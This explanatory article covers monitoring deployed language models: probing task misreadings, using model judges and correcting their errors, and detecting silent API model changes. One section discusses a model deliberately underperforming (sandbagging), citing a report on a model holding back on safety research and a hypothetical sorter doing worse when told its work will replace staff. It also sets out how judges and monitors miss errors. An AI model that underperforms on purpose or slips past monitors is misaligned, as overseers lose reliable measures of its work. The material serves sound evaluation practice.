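If the misreading comes from the system prompt or the model itself, re-querying the model in a fresh conversation reproduces the fault and the two answers agree. Agreement is therefore evidence only about the effect of the earlier conversation. The answers can also differ when the model hasn't misread the task. If a customer wrote "still down" an hour after reporting an outage, a re-query that includes only the second message may produce a different label because it lacks the first, so disagreement is a reason to read the ticket before concluding that the model misread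 its task.

### Asking the model what its task is

The easiest test is to ask the sorter which tickets it should mark urgent. Questions like this work reasonably well with people but are much less reliable with language models. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) notes that asking someone to explain a principle, handle a counterfactual or solve a hard case can reveal how competent they are, even if they have no track record. The discriminating tickets and input changes are close to the last two.

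*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that correctly define a concept can also apply it. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as a slant rhyme or the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were right. After defining a concept correctly, the model then had to recognise examples of it, produce an example, and edit a text so that it did or didn't qualify. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". Asked separately, it recognised that the two words don't rhyme.

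Mancoridis and colleagues report failure rates of 0.55 for recognising examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing. The first figure is easy to misread. A model that guesses gets half of the yes-or-no questions right, so they doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1. The models actually got about 27% of these questions wrong. (The conference text by Mancoridis and colleagues has 0.44 as the overall figure, but the seven models' rates in the same table average 0.55.)

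A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects to this doubling and halves all three rates to undo it, although the paper doubled only the first. It points out more convincingly that the study tested no people for comparison, and that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. The reply still accepts that people would probably fail less often than the models did, and treats the results as some evidence that models generalise badly. For an operator, the gap between stating a rule and applying it matters more than the missing comparison, because a sorter with that gap is a problem however common the same fault is in students.

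The models in that study are now old, but newer ones show a similar gap when they have to keep following a rule. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a standing rule at the start of a conversation, such as answering in exactly three bullet points. Later they made two copies of the conversation, giving the model its next task in one and asking it to restate the rule in the other, so that the question could not act as a reminder. The models broke the rule in 79 of 875 answers, and in 70 of those cases they restated it correctly in the other copy. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but the proportion was similar without it (27 of 32).

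These figures give a rough estimate of how much a correct restatement should reassure an operator. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 10% chance that the sorter has switched rules. Assume that a sorter that has switched still states the right rule 88.6% of the time, as in the failures Zhu and Yuan reported, and that a sorter that hasn't switched always does. Hearing the right rule then lowers the chance of a switch only from 10% to 9%. Under the same assumptions, hearing the wrong rule would prove that the sorter had switched. The test is therefore useful because it occasionally produces a wrong answer, though a right answer is very weak evidence that the sorter hasn't switched.

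In one large experiment, a model's correct restatement of its constraints did not indicate whether its work followed them. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had models write research proposals under fixed constraints while a simulated user kept asking for more novelty and extra components. He also asked the models to restate the constraints in a copy of the conversation. All 1,423 final restatements that weren't cut off by a length limit met his standard for correctness, whether or not the proposal followed the constraints. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader, the share of runs that broke or stretched a constraint despite a correct restatement ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B.

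Most of those runs had only stretched a constraint, and the shares were higher with a different grader. People who rated a sample without knowing the conditions still found outright violations in 36.6% of proposals written under pressure, compared with 7.7% of those written in one go. Some of these models may have understood the constraints but given more weight to the user's latest request, so the proposals aren't clear cases of misreading. They do show that a model can keep stating its task correctly while its work drifts away from that task.

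### Misreading, inability or unwillingness?

A model that states a rule and breaks it may be unable to follow it. When Zhu and Yuan extended some conversations to 50 turns, six models recalled every numerical rule but broke 5 of 24. All five failures involved counting something in the answer, such as words, so rewording the rule would probably not have helped. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes the same pattern in models that explain perfectly how to compare 9.11 with 9.90 but can't do it reliably.

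One way to rule out inability is to make the task clearer and see whether the errors disappear. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which a model was meant to pick the even number from a list. It was shown examples such as 2 from [2, 5] and 4 from [4, 3]. The even number always came first, so the examples also fitted the rule "pick the first number". On new lists, the model never picked the even number. When the examples included 4 from [3, 4], it got 94% of the same lists right, which shows that it had been able to pick even numbers but was following the other rule.

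Clearer examples sometimes close only part of the gap. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models can use what they recognise about other people's mental states. On one benchmark, a Llama model recognised the mental state 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the questions that required applying it. On another, adding examples to the prompt raised the model's accuracy on multi-step questions from 40.9% to 61.5%, so some of its errors weren't due to a fixed limit on its ability. The remaining errors could have any of the three causes that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists for such gaps: the model lacks the ability, has it but doesn't use it unprompted, or has the relevant information internally but doesn't connect that information to its actions.

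An operator can separate inability from unwillingness by using matched tasks that need the same work and differ only in how the prompt presents them. OpenAI used this design in its November 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra's underperformance on safety research. The internet provider could run 100 tickets through two prompts, one of which adds that the labels will help the company replace its support staff. The sorter might get 14 tickets right only without that sentence and 2 right only with it. If the sentence had no effect, the chance of a split at least that uneven in the same direction would be about 0.2%. The sorter labelled those 14 tickets correctly without the sentence, so it is able to do them.

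The sorter could still be misreading the task, because the extra sentence may have changed what it takes "urgent" to mean. If most of the 14 errors are on calm outages and angry letters about bills, the tickets on which the two readings disagree, the sentence has probably led the sorter to judge urgency by how upset the customer is. If the errors are spread evenly across all four kinds of ticket, the sorter is more likely to be holding back.

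### Somebody has to think of the other reading

The main limit of these tests is that the operator must already suspect a particular misreading. All 40 tickets test whether the sorter is responding to lost service or to tone. If the sorter has instead started to ignore outages reported by private households, and all 40 tickets come from businesses, it will get a perfect score.

Mancoridis and colleagues give a formal account of why this is a bigger problem with models than with people. Let *f\** be the correct interpretation of a concept and *F* the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A *keystone set* is a smallest set of questions *S* such that

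*if f is in F, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\**

A keystone set *S* includes, for every misunderstanding people have of a concept, at least one question that someone with that misunderstanding would get wrong. Exams can be short because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. If a model can misunderstand a concept in a way that no person does, it may pass every question in *S* and still have the wrong rule. Adding more questions helped only modestly in the paper's simulations.

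The rival reading may also rely on a feature that a person would never think of using. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) pairs rules that fit the same examples, such as whether a sentence's main verb is in the "-ing" form and whether the sentence starts with "The". Similarly, a model that sorts tickets might rely on whether the customer opens with "Good morning".

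Requirements that the prompt leaves out are a good source of possible misreadings to test. Yang and colleagues collected such requirements from existing prompts, by having a model brainstorm possible failures, and by having it analyse mistakes in real outputs. Human annotators then chose the ones that mattered. On average, models followed a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when the prompt didn't state it. They met 70.7% of unstated format requirements almost every time, but did so for only 22.9% of those that apply under certain conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather. For the ticket sorter, a conditional requirement might be that slow connections count as urgent for hospitals.

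Across updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3, success rates fell by more than 20 points on 5.9% of unstated requirements. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. Success rates also varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another when a requirement was unstated as when it was stated. These models are old, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current ones, but the result is a good reason to write test cases for behaviour that nobody has had to ask for.

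Putting every requirement into the prompt can make a model less likely to follow them. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 70B followed single requirements 98.7% of the time on average, but when the prompt listed 19 at once, the figure fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. Yang and colleagues recommend checking all known requirements regularly, whether or not the prompt states them.

Random checks are better than the 40 tickets at finding readings that nobody has listed. A random sample includes whatever customers happen to send, so it can contain mistakes that the operator would never have thought to test for. If several of those mistakes involve outages reported by households, the operator has found a new possible misreading and can write 40 tickets to test for it.

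## Experiments on using another model as the judge

To save people's time, many companies leave most of the checking to a *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's outputs.

### From a rubric to a daily score

The operator first writes a *rubric*, the criteria that the judge should apply. For the ticket sorter, it might be: "Pass the label if it is 'urgent' and the sender has lost service, or if it is 'normal' and the sender has not. Otherwise fail it." The judge receives the rubric, a ticket and the sorter's label, and returns pass or fail. The operator decides what share of tickets to send to the judge, plots the daily pass rate, and can monitor it with a CUSUM chart or a betting test.

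A model judge is cheap enough to grade every item. Li describes a set-up in which a cheap judge does this and a stronger one grades a sample. At Li's prices, grading 1,000 short items costs about $0.20 with the cheap judge and $1.56 with the strong one. Grading all of a day's tickets also makes it possible to score households, hospitals and billing complaints separately, whereas a sample of 50 human checks is too small to divide this way.

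But the judge can misread its own task too. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the grading criterion for 1,000 health conversations with replies from Gemma and Llama models, leaving everything else the same. If the judge followed the criterion, it would reverse its verdict every time, but it did so for only 16.8% of Gemma's replies and 32.2% of Llama's. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty despite a manual check, but that probably doesn't explain most of the shortfall.

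### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Even a judge that reads its rubric correctly will fail some right labels and pass some wrong ones. Let *p* be the sorter's true accuracy, *a* the share of right labels that the judge passes, and *b* the share of wrong labels that it fails. Then

*observed pass rate = a · p + (1 − b) · (1 − p)*

Suppose *a* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.60, so the judge passes 40% of wrong labels. When the sorter's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the pass rate falls from 89.5% to 84%:

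*0.95 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.895*

*0.95 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.84*

The dashboard shows only about half of the decline, because each point of lost accuracy lowers the pass rate by *a + b − 1*, or 0.55 points. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the operator would need about 220 judged tickets to notice the drop, or about 70 human-checked ones. The judge is still good value because each judged ticket costs a fraction of a cent.

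An operator who knows *a* and *b* can recover the true accuracy:

*p = (observed pass rate + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)*

For a pass rate of 84%, this gives 0.44/0.55, or 80%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. The operator estimates *a* and *b* from a *calibration set*, a batch of outputs that both people and the judge have graded.

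The correction fails if the judge shares the sorter's misreading. That could happen if the operator copied the line about frustrated customers from the sorter's prompt into the judge's. The judge then passes the new errors as readily as it passes right labels:

| Sorter's label | Share of tickets | Share the judge passes | Contribution to the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80% | 95% | 76 points |
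| Wrong in the old ways | 10% | 40% | 4 points |
| Wrong because of the misreading | 10% | 95% | 9.5 points |

The total is 89.5%, the same as before the sorter went wrong. The formula therefore gives an estimated accuracy of 90%, although the true accuracy is 80%. Judging more tickets would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

### Combining judged tickets with human checks

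*Prediction-powered inference* can detect this problem. People check a small random sample of current tickets, and the judge grades those as well as a much larger number that nobody checks. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate, which in this case is

*accuracy ≈ H + λ · (J_unchecked − J_checked)*

Here *H* is the share of checked tickets that people find to be right, and the two *J*s are the judge's pass rates on the unchecked and checked tickets. The number *λ* sets how much weight the judge gets.

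Suppose the judge passes 89.5% of 10,000 unchecked tickets. Staff check another 200 and find 162 (81%) right, while the judge passes 181 (90.5%) of them. The judge passes too many tickets, but this doesn't inflate the estimate, because the formula uses only the difference between its two pass rates. Its pass rate is one percentage point higher on the checked tickets, which suggests that they were slightly easier than average. With *λ* set to 1, the estimate is 81 + 89.5 − 90.5 = 80%.

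For any fixed *λ*, the estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is, and a well-chosen *λ* makes it at least as precise as the human checks alone. A better judge adds more precision. At a true accuracy of 80%, the judge with *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.60 would make 200 human checks as informative as about 310. If the judge shared the misreading, the same 200 checks would be only as informative as about 230. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) tested the method with correct answers for just 5% of the questions. On three benchmarks, its confidence intervals contained the true value 89% to 95% of the time.

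The method assumes that the checked tickets are representative of the unchecked ones. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most uses of it in AI evaluation assume that earlier results don't influence which cases people check, although some newer versions relax this. Staff who check only the tickets that customers complained about would break the assumption. So would an operator who reuses last month's human checks, as the expected estimates show:

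| Situation | True accuracy | Judge's pass rate | Error correction, old calibration | Prediction-powered, old checks | Prediction-powered, current checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decline | 90% | 89.5% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| More errors of the old kinds | 80% | 84% | 80% | 84.5% | 80% |
| New errors that the judge shares | 80% | 89.5% | 90% | 90% | 80% |

The error correction has an advantage in the second row because it requires only that the judge's error rates stay the same. In the third row, only current human checks give the right answer.

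### How well judges agree with people

Judges agree with people best when the question leaves little room for opinion. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could tell if points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, it recognised 87% of the similar pairs and 97% of the dissimilar ones, so the researchers used it on 65,704 pairs and applied the error correction. Guessing which of two chatbot answers a person liked better is much harder. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with the human choice in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons. People's preferences are noisy, so no judge could get close to 100%.

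A yes-or-no rubric doesn't guarantee high agreement. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three of the cheaper current models on nine sets of human-graded work. On yes-or-no criteria for chemistry answers and health advice, the judges matched the human verdict 70% to 80% of the time. When they rated language learners' essays on a scale, they matched the human rating exactly only 14% to 30% of the time, while a human rater matched the other raters 51% of the time. On one set of dialogue replies, they did about as well as the human raters.

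Model judges are cheap enough for a company to judge everything. All 5,003 verdicts cost about $20 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 6 cents with Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Jev was significantly less accurate than the larger judges in only 4 of 27 comparisons.

It is less certain whether a judge also saves human work. Lee and colleagues compared using human labels to estimate a judge's error rates with using the same number to measure the accuracy of current outputs directly. By their formula, if a sorter is 90% accurate, the judge must be right about 93% of the time on both the sorter's correct and incorrect labels for calibration to give the more precise result. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot preferences was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark. However, the operator can reuse calibration labels every day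 until the judge's error rates change.

### Errors that judges share with the models they grade

There is good evidence that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

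Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, with the judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated stronger models because it rejected correct answers that differed from its own. These judges had no rubric, and a rubric that defines "urgent" precisely should leave less room for shared errors. A rubric that only asks whether the label is "appropriate" leaves the judge to apply its own standard of urgency, much as Kim and colleagues' judges relied on their own answers.

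A judge's error rates can also depend on which model it is grading, even on the same questions. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two small models' answers to biology questions. The value of *a + b − 1* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Applying one shared error correction to both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Prediction-powered inference with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points. An operator who replaces the model behind the ticket sorter should therefore recalibrate the judge, even if the judge hasn't changed.

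Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The correction for tickets from the same street applies here as well, so the three judges are worth

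*3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4 independent judges*

Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the benchmark, since judges that answer correctly are all marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. But the pattern appears on more than one test. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Asking the same judge repeatedly adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), taking five votes from a small Qwen model instead of one raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

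Hossain and colleagues found very little correlation (0.07) between the errors of frontier models and those of small open models. Combining six frontier judges with five small ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was still slightly less accurate (91.5%) than that of three frontier models alone (93.3%). A small judge may be most useful when it disagrees with the others, since the operator can pass those cases to a person.

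None of these experiments measured how often a judge adopts a deployed model's misreading, so the 95% in the worked example is only an assumption. An operator can measure it for any misreading that somebody has thought of. The 40 discriminating tickets from the earlier tests will do, if the operator attaches the wrong label to each: "normal" for the calm outages and "urgent" for the angry letters about working connections. A judge that fails 38 of them would catch a switch to the upset rule. If it passes 38, it shares the misreading, and its daily score is useless for detecting it. (Judges may also miss improvements, such as a fix that a user's complaint prompted.)

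### Scores that move when the judge is updated

The judge is usually a rented model too, and its provider can change it. Suppose an update makes the judge stricter, so that it passes 90% of correct labels instead of 95%. The sorter is still 90% accurate, but its pass rate drops from 89.5% to 85%. With the old values of *a* and *b*, the error correction gives an estimated accuracy of 82%, and the operator starts looking for a fault in the sorter even though only the judge has changed.

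Real updates can cause larger shifts. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models graded 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All five version changes in the study shifted the average score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite graded them 125 points higher than its predecessor. Judges are usually chosen by how well their scores correlate with human scores, which would not have revealed such differences. The correlations were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest judge's average score was 219 points below the most lenient one's.

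Sunkavalli proposes regrading a fixed set of essays with each new version of the judge. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the smallest shift, of 19 points, required about 100. Recalibrating on 100 human-graded essays removed the false decline of 133 points but didn't make the judges agree with people about individual essays. After recalibration, the harshest of the cheap judges still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of a pass mark.

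Recalibration can't repair every update. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compares old and new versions of three open models as graders of research proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each one. Its average score had risen, but correcting for that wouldn't have helped because the scores no longer distinguished good proposals from bad. The same version could still tell good work from bad when it reviewed code. Zhang and Yang suggest an audit of about 200 calls before using a new judge. If all the scores have moved together, the operator can recalibrate. If the ranking has changed, the operator has to regrade the old outputs. If most scores are identical, the new judge shouldn't be used for that task.

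A comparison can still hold after a change of judge if the same judge grades both sides. *GenRubric* (2026) replaced its judge, Qwen3.5-27B, with GLM-5.2. The trained models still beat the corresponding untrained ones on every measure, though the order among the trained models changed slightly. An operator can therefore store the sorter's outputs from the baseline period and have a new judge grade them alongside this week's.

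To detect unannounced updates to the judge, Li proposes mixing *anchors* into the live stream, which are checked cases with fixed outputs and human grades. The current judge regrades them at regular intervals. The sorter can't affect the anchors, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed. When both the live scores and the anchors set off alarms, the monitor attributes the change to the judge if the anchors' alarm comes before the live one or soon after it.

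Li tested this by telling a judge to grade more strictly partway through a stream. With 200 anchors, one of which the judge regraded after every five live items, the monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 120 on another. With too few anchors, the monitor can be wrong more often than right. In a test with a simulated change, 50 anchors and one regrading every 20 items, it attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed, because the live scores triggered their alarm long before the anchor scores did. Anchors also can't reveal a misreading that the judge has shared with the deployed model from the start, because the judge's grades on them don't change.

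### When the people grading change their criteria

All these corrections treat human grades as a fixed standard, but people's criteria can change as they grade. *Who Validates the Validators?* reports this criteria drift in a study of nine practitioners who tried EvalGen, a tool that uses people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades to select automatic checks. Most of them worked on a prompt that extracted well-known entities from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two had insisted that every extracted entity be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they decided it was enough if most were. One participant gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, to be consistent with earlier grades.

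This was a small study with sessions of about an hour, so it can't show how common the problem is in a company that has graded tickets for a year. But it does show how a calibration set can go wrong. If staff treat very slow connections as normal for the first 100 tickets and as urgent for the next 100, a judge that consistently follows either rule will seem to make mistakes in one half of the set, and the estimates of *a* and *b* will reflect a mix of two standards. Participants wanted to go back and change earlier grades, which suggests that staff could regrade the first tickets after finishing the last ones.

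Later work applies a similar idea to the models. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the term *semantic drift* for changes in what a criterion means in practice while its wording stays the same. This can happen when training keeps updating the judge along with the model it grades. The survey measures it as

*drift = 1 − correlation(current scores, original scores)*

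where both sets of scores are for the same outputs. This would detect a judge that has started to reward different things. It would miss one that has become equally harsher on everything, because subtracting 133 points from every essay leaves the correlation at 1. An operator should therefore compare the average scores as well.

The same comparison works for people. If staff grade 50 tickets a week, the operator can mix in ten from last quarter without their old grades. If staff now give "urgent" to several tickets about very slow connections that they graded "normal" in the spring, they have changed the standard, and the operator needs to update both the sorter's prompt and the judge's rubric.

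## Repeated measurement of live models

An operator who rents a model can't inspect it, but can send it the same prompts at different times and compare the replies. The best-known study of this kind, from 2023, shows how easily people can mistake a change in a model's behavior for a loss of ability.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same questions to the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one task, the models were told to think step by step and say whether a number such as 17,077 is prime. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Another task was to write programs for 50 easy problems from the practice site LeetCode. The share of GPT-4's replies that ran and passed the site's tests without edits fell from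 52% to 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor objected the same month in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). They pointed out that the first version of the study used 500 numbers that were all prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime". They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, all four models were equally bad at the task and only the default guess had changed.

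A revised version of the study, from October 2023, includes 500 composites. Splitting its results by kind of number gives a way to check this:

| | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes recognised | 97.6% | 2.4% | 14.8% | 86.8% |
| Composites recognised | 70.4% | 99.8% | 84.4% | 65.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |

Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the June version of GPT-4 almost always answered "composite", as it did for 98.7% of all the numbers. But the March version did not always guess "prime", since it recognised 70% of the composites. The disagreement probably comes from the choice of numbers. To rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit, Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30, which make up about 95% of the composites in the range tested. The March version apparently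 recognised many of these composites and guessed "prime" for the rest.

The June version had also stopped writing out its steps, although the prompt still asked for them. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. In March, the step-by-step instruction had raised GPT-4's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but in June it made no difference. Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the June version skipped the steps, but they doubted that the steps mattered, because the March version often listed the possible factors without dividing by any of them. The 24-point gain in March suggests that the steps helped anyway.

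The result for programs has a simpler explanation. The June version put formatting marks around its code, of the kind used to display code on web pages, and these stopped the code from running. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed everything that wasn't code, GPT-4's score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor had complained that the first version of the study never checked whether the code was correct.

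The way a model formats its answers can also make it look worse than it is before an update. On questions that require several Wikipedia searches, GPT-4 scored 1.2% in March and 37.8% in June, partly because the surrounding software couldn't parse some correct answers from March. Very strict scoring has a similar effect. GPT-4's score for putting a yes-or-no answer in square brackets fell from 99.5% to 0.5% because the June version had started to capitalise the answer, although it still used the brackets.

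Chen, Zaharia and Zou showed that an unchanged prompt can break a company's software when the model behind it changes. Narayanan and Kapoor showed that this study gave no evidence of lost ability, but they agreed that changed behaviour still breaks products. In an October talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same capability. Zou told a reporter that it was hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse (quoted in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

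The coding failure is the clearest misreading among these results. GPT-4 could still solve the problems, and the prompt asked for only the code, but the June version wrote its answers as if for a person to read on a screen. The prime-number result is harder to classify, because a model that skips its working and guesses may be unable to do the task.

OpenAI offered the March and June versions separately, so the study didn't show a model changing while its name stayed the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) nevertheless cites the fall from 52% to 10% as happening without any version change.

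### Change behind a fixed name

There is better evidence from 2025 that a live model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tests how chatbots respond to a simulated user who is drifting into delusion, and counts good behaviour, such as pushing back, and bad behaviour, such as flattery. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good when tested through OpenAI's API. In October, good behaviour outweighed bad by a similar margin. The comparison uses only 14 opening prompts, and a different group ran the August tests, so differences in procedure could have contributed. But ChatGPT-4o behaved about the same in both months, which makes that explanation less likely.

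The same research found large differences in behavior between the API and the ChatGPT website. ChatGPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. An operator who tests a model through one route may therefore learn little about how it behaves through another.

A comparison over time also needs an estimate of how much replies vary when nothing has changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou estimated this by giving each version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey twice. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while answers from the two versions differed from each other on 27%.

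Even this precaution can fail if the repeated runs are more alike than the runs being compared. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score the same items twice a day in the weeks before the November 2026 midterms. Every model's scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. The cause could be daily drift, but it could also be the order of the items, which the researchers shuffled every day and kept fixed within the day.

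### Cheap ways to detect a change

Running a benchmark every hour is expensive, so recent methods look for the smallest request that would reveal a change.

*Log-probability tracking* sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. The provider returns the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, partly because a server processes many users' requests together, so the method compares averages. If *āᵢ* is the average for token *i* in the earlier period and *b̄ᵢ* the average in the later one, the size of the change over *n* tokens is

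*S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|*

Suppose one token's average falls from −1.20 to −1.35 (a probability of about 30% falling to 26%) and another's rises from −2.50 to −2.40. Then *S* is (0.15 + 0.10)/2 = 0.125. The method tests whether chance could produce a value this large using the same kind of random-split test as Leshin and colleagues' monitor.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* estimates that tracking a model's log probabilities with one request an hour would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models and tested whether each method could distinguish them from the originals. Log probability tracking ranked an altered model as more likely to have changed than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the better of the older methods, which tests the model on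 100 algebra questions. All the methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights and changes the model very little.

The researchers then tracked 189 live endpoints (a model as served by a particular provider) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They used a strict threshold, so smaller changes would not have counted. None of the 37 was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 affected models whose weights are public, which users might expect to be more stable. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two replied that they couldn't share details, and two never answered.

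Most endpoints don't return log-probabilities. *B3IT*, the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, instead combines prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied with the lowest possible temperature. If a model's internal score for one token exceeds its score for the other by *Δ*, and the temperature is *T*, it chooses the first with probability

*P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/T))*

When the scores are tied, *P* is 50% at any temperature. If an update raises one score by 0.01, *P* becomes 50.25% at a temperature of 1, and an operator would need roughly 250,000 requests to notice the change. At a temperature of 0.001, *P* becomes 99.995%, and a handful of requests is enough.

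To find such prompts, B3IT sends many random one-token prompts three times each and keeps those whose replies differ. On most endpoints, it finds one in fewer than 1,500 requests. It then sends five of these prompts three times each at every check. If nothing has changed and the two replies to a prompt are equally likely, all three replies agree a quarter of the time. The chance that this happens for all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000, so agreement on all five is good evidence of a change.

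B3IT ranked altered models above unaltered ones 90% of the time, and 87% of the time after a single step of fine-tuning, with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year. That price covers fifteen requests an hour, while log-probability tracking makes only one, which makes B3IT look much more expensive. In 23 days on 53 live endpoints, it found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of one provider, Together AI, confirmed that requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters had started going to a different model with 14 billion. B3IT can't be used cheaply where a model reasons before it answers and the provider hides the reasoning, because the first token is then hidden too.

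Both methods compare a model with its own past, so they can't show whether it was the right model to begin with. The *rank-based uniformity test* can, if the model's weights are public. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes comparing the provider's model with a genuine copy run locally. The testers send 100 ordinary user prompts to the provider once each and to the copy 100 times each. They score every reply by how well the genuine model predicts its words, then rank the provider's reply to each prompt against the copy's 100 replies. If it scores higher than 37 of them, its rank is 0.37. When the two models are the same, the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and clustering suggests a different model.

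Providers might serve an altered model for only some requests, so Zhu and colleagues averaged the detection rate over every share of altered requests, from none to all. The average was between 86% and 90% for hidden prompts that remove a model's safety limits, and between 39% and 64% for weights stored in 4 bits. For 8-bit weights it was only 5% to 13%, and the test's false-alarm rate was 5%. Trivial differences are less likely to trigger this test than one that compares text letter by letter. One provider's replies lacked a space at the start, and the letter-by-letter test flagged the provider every time until the researchers restored the space.

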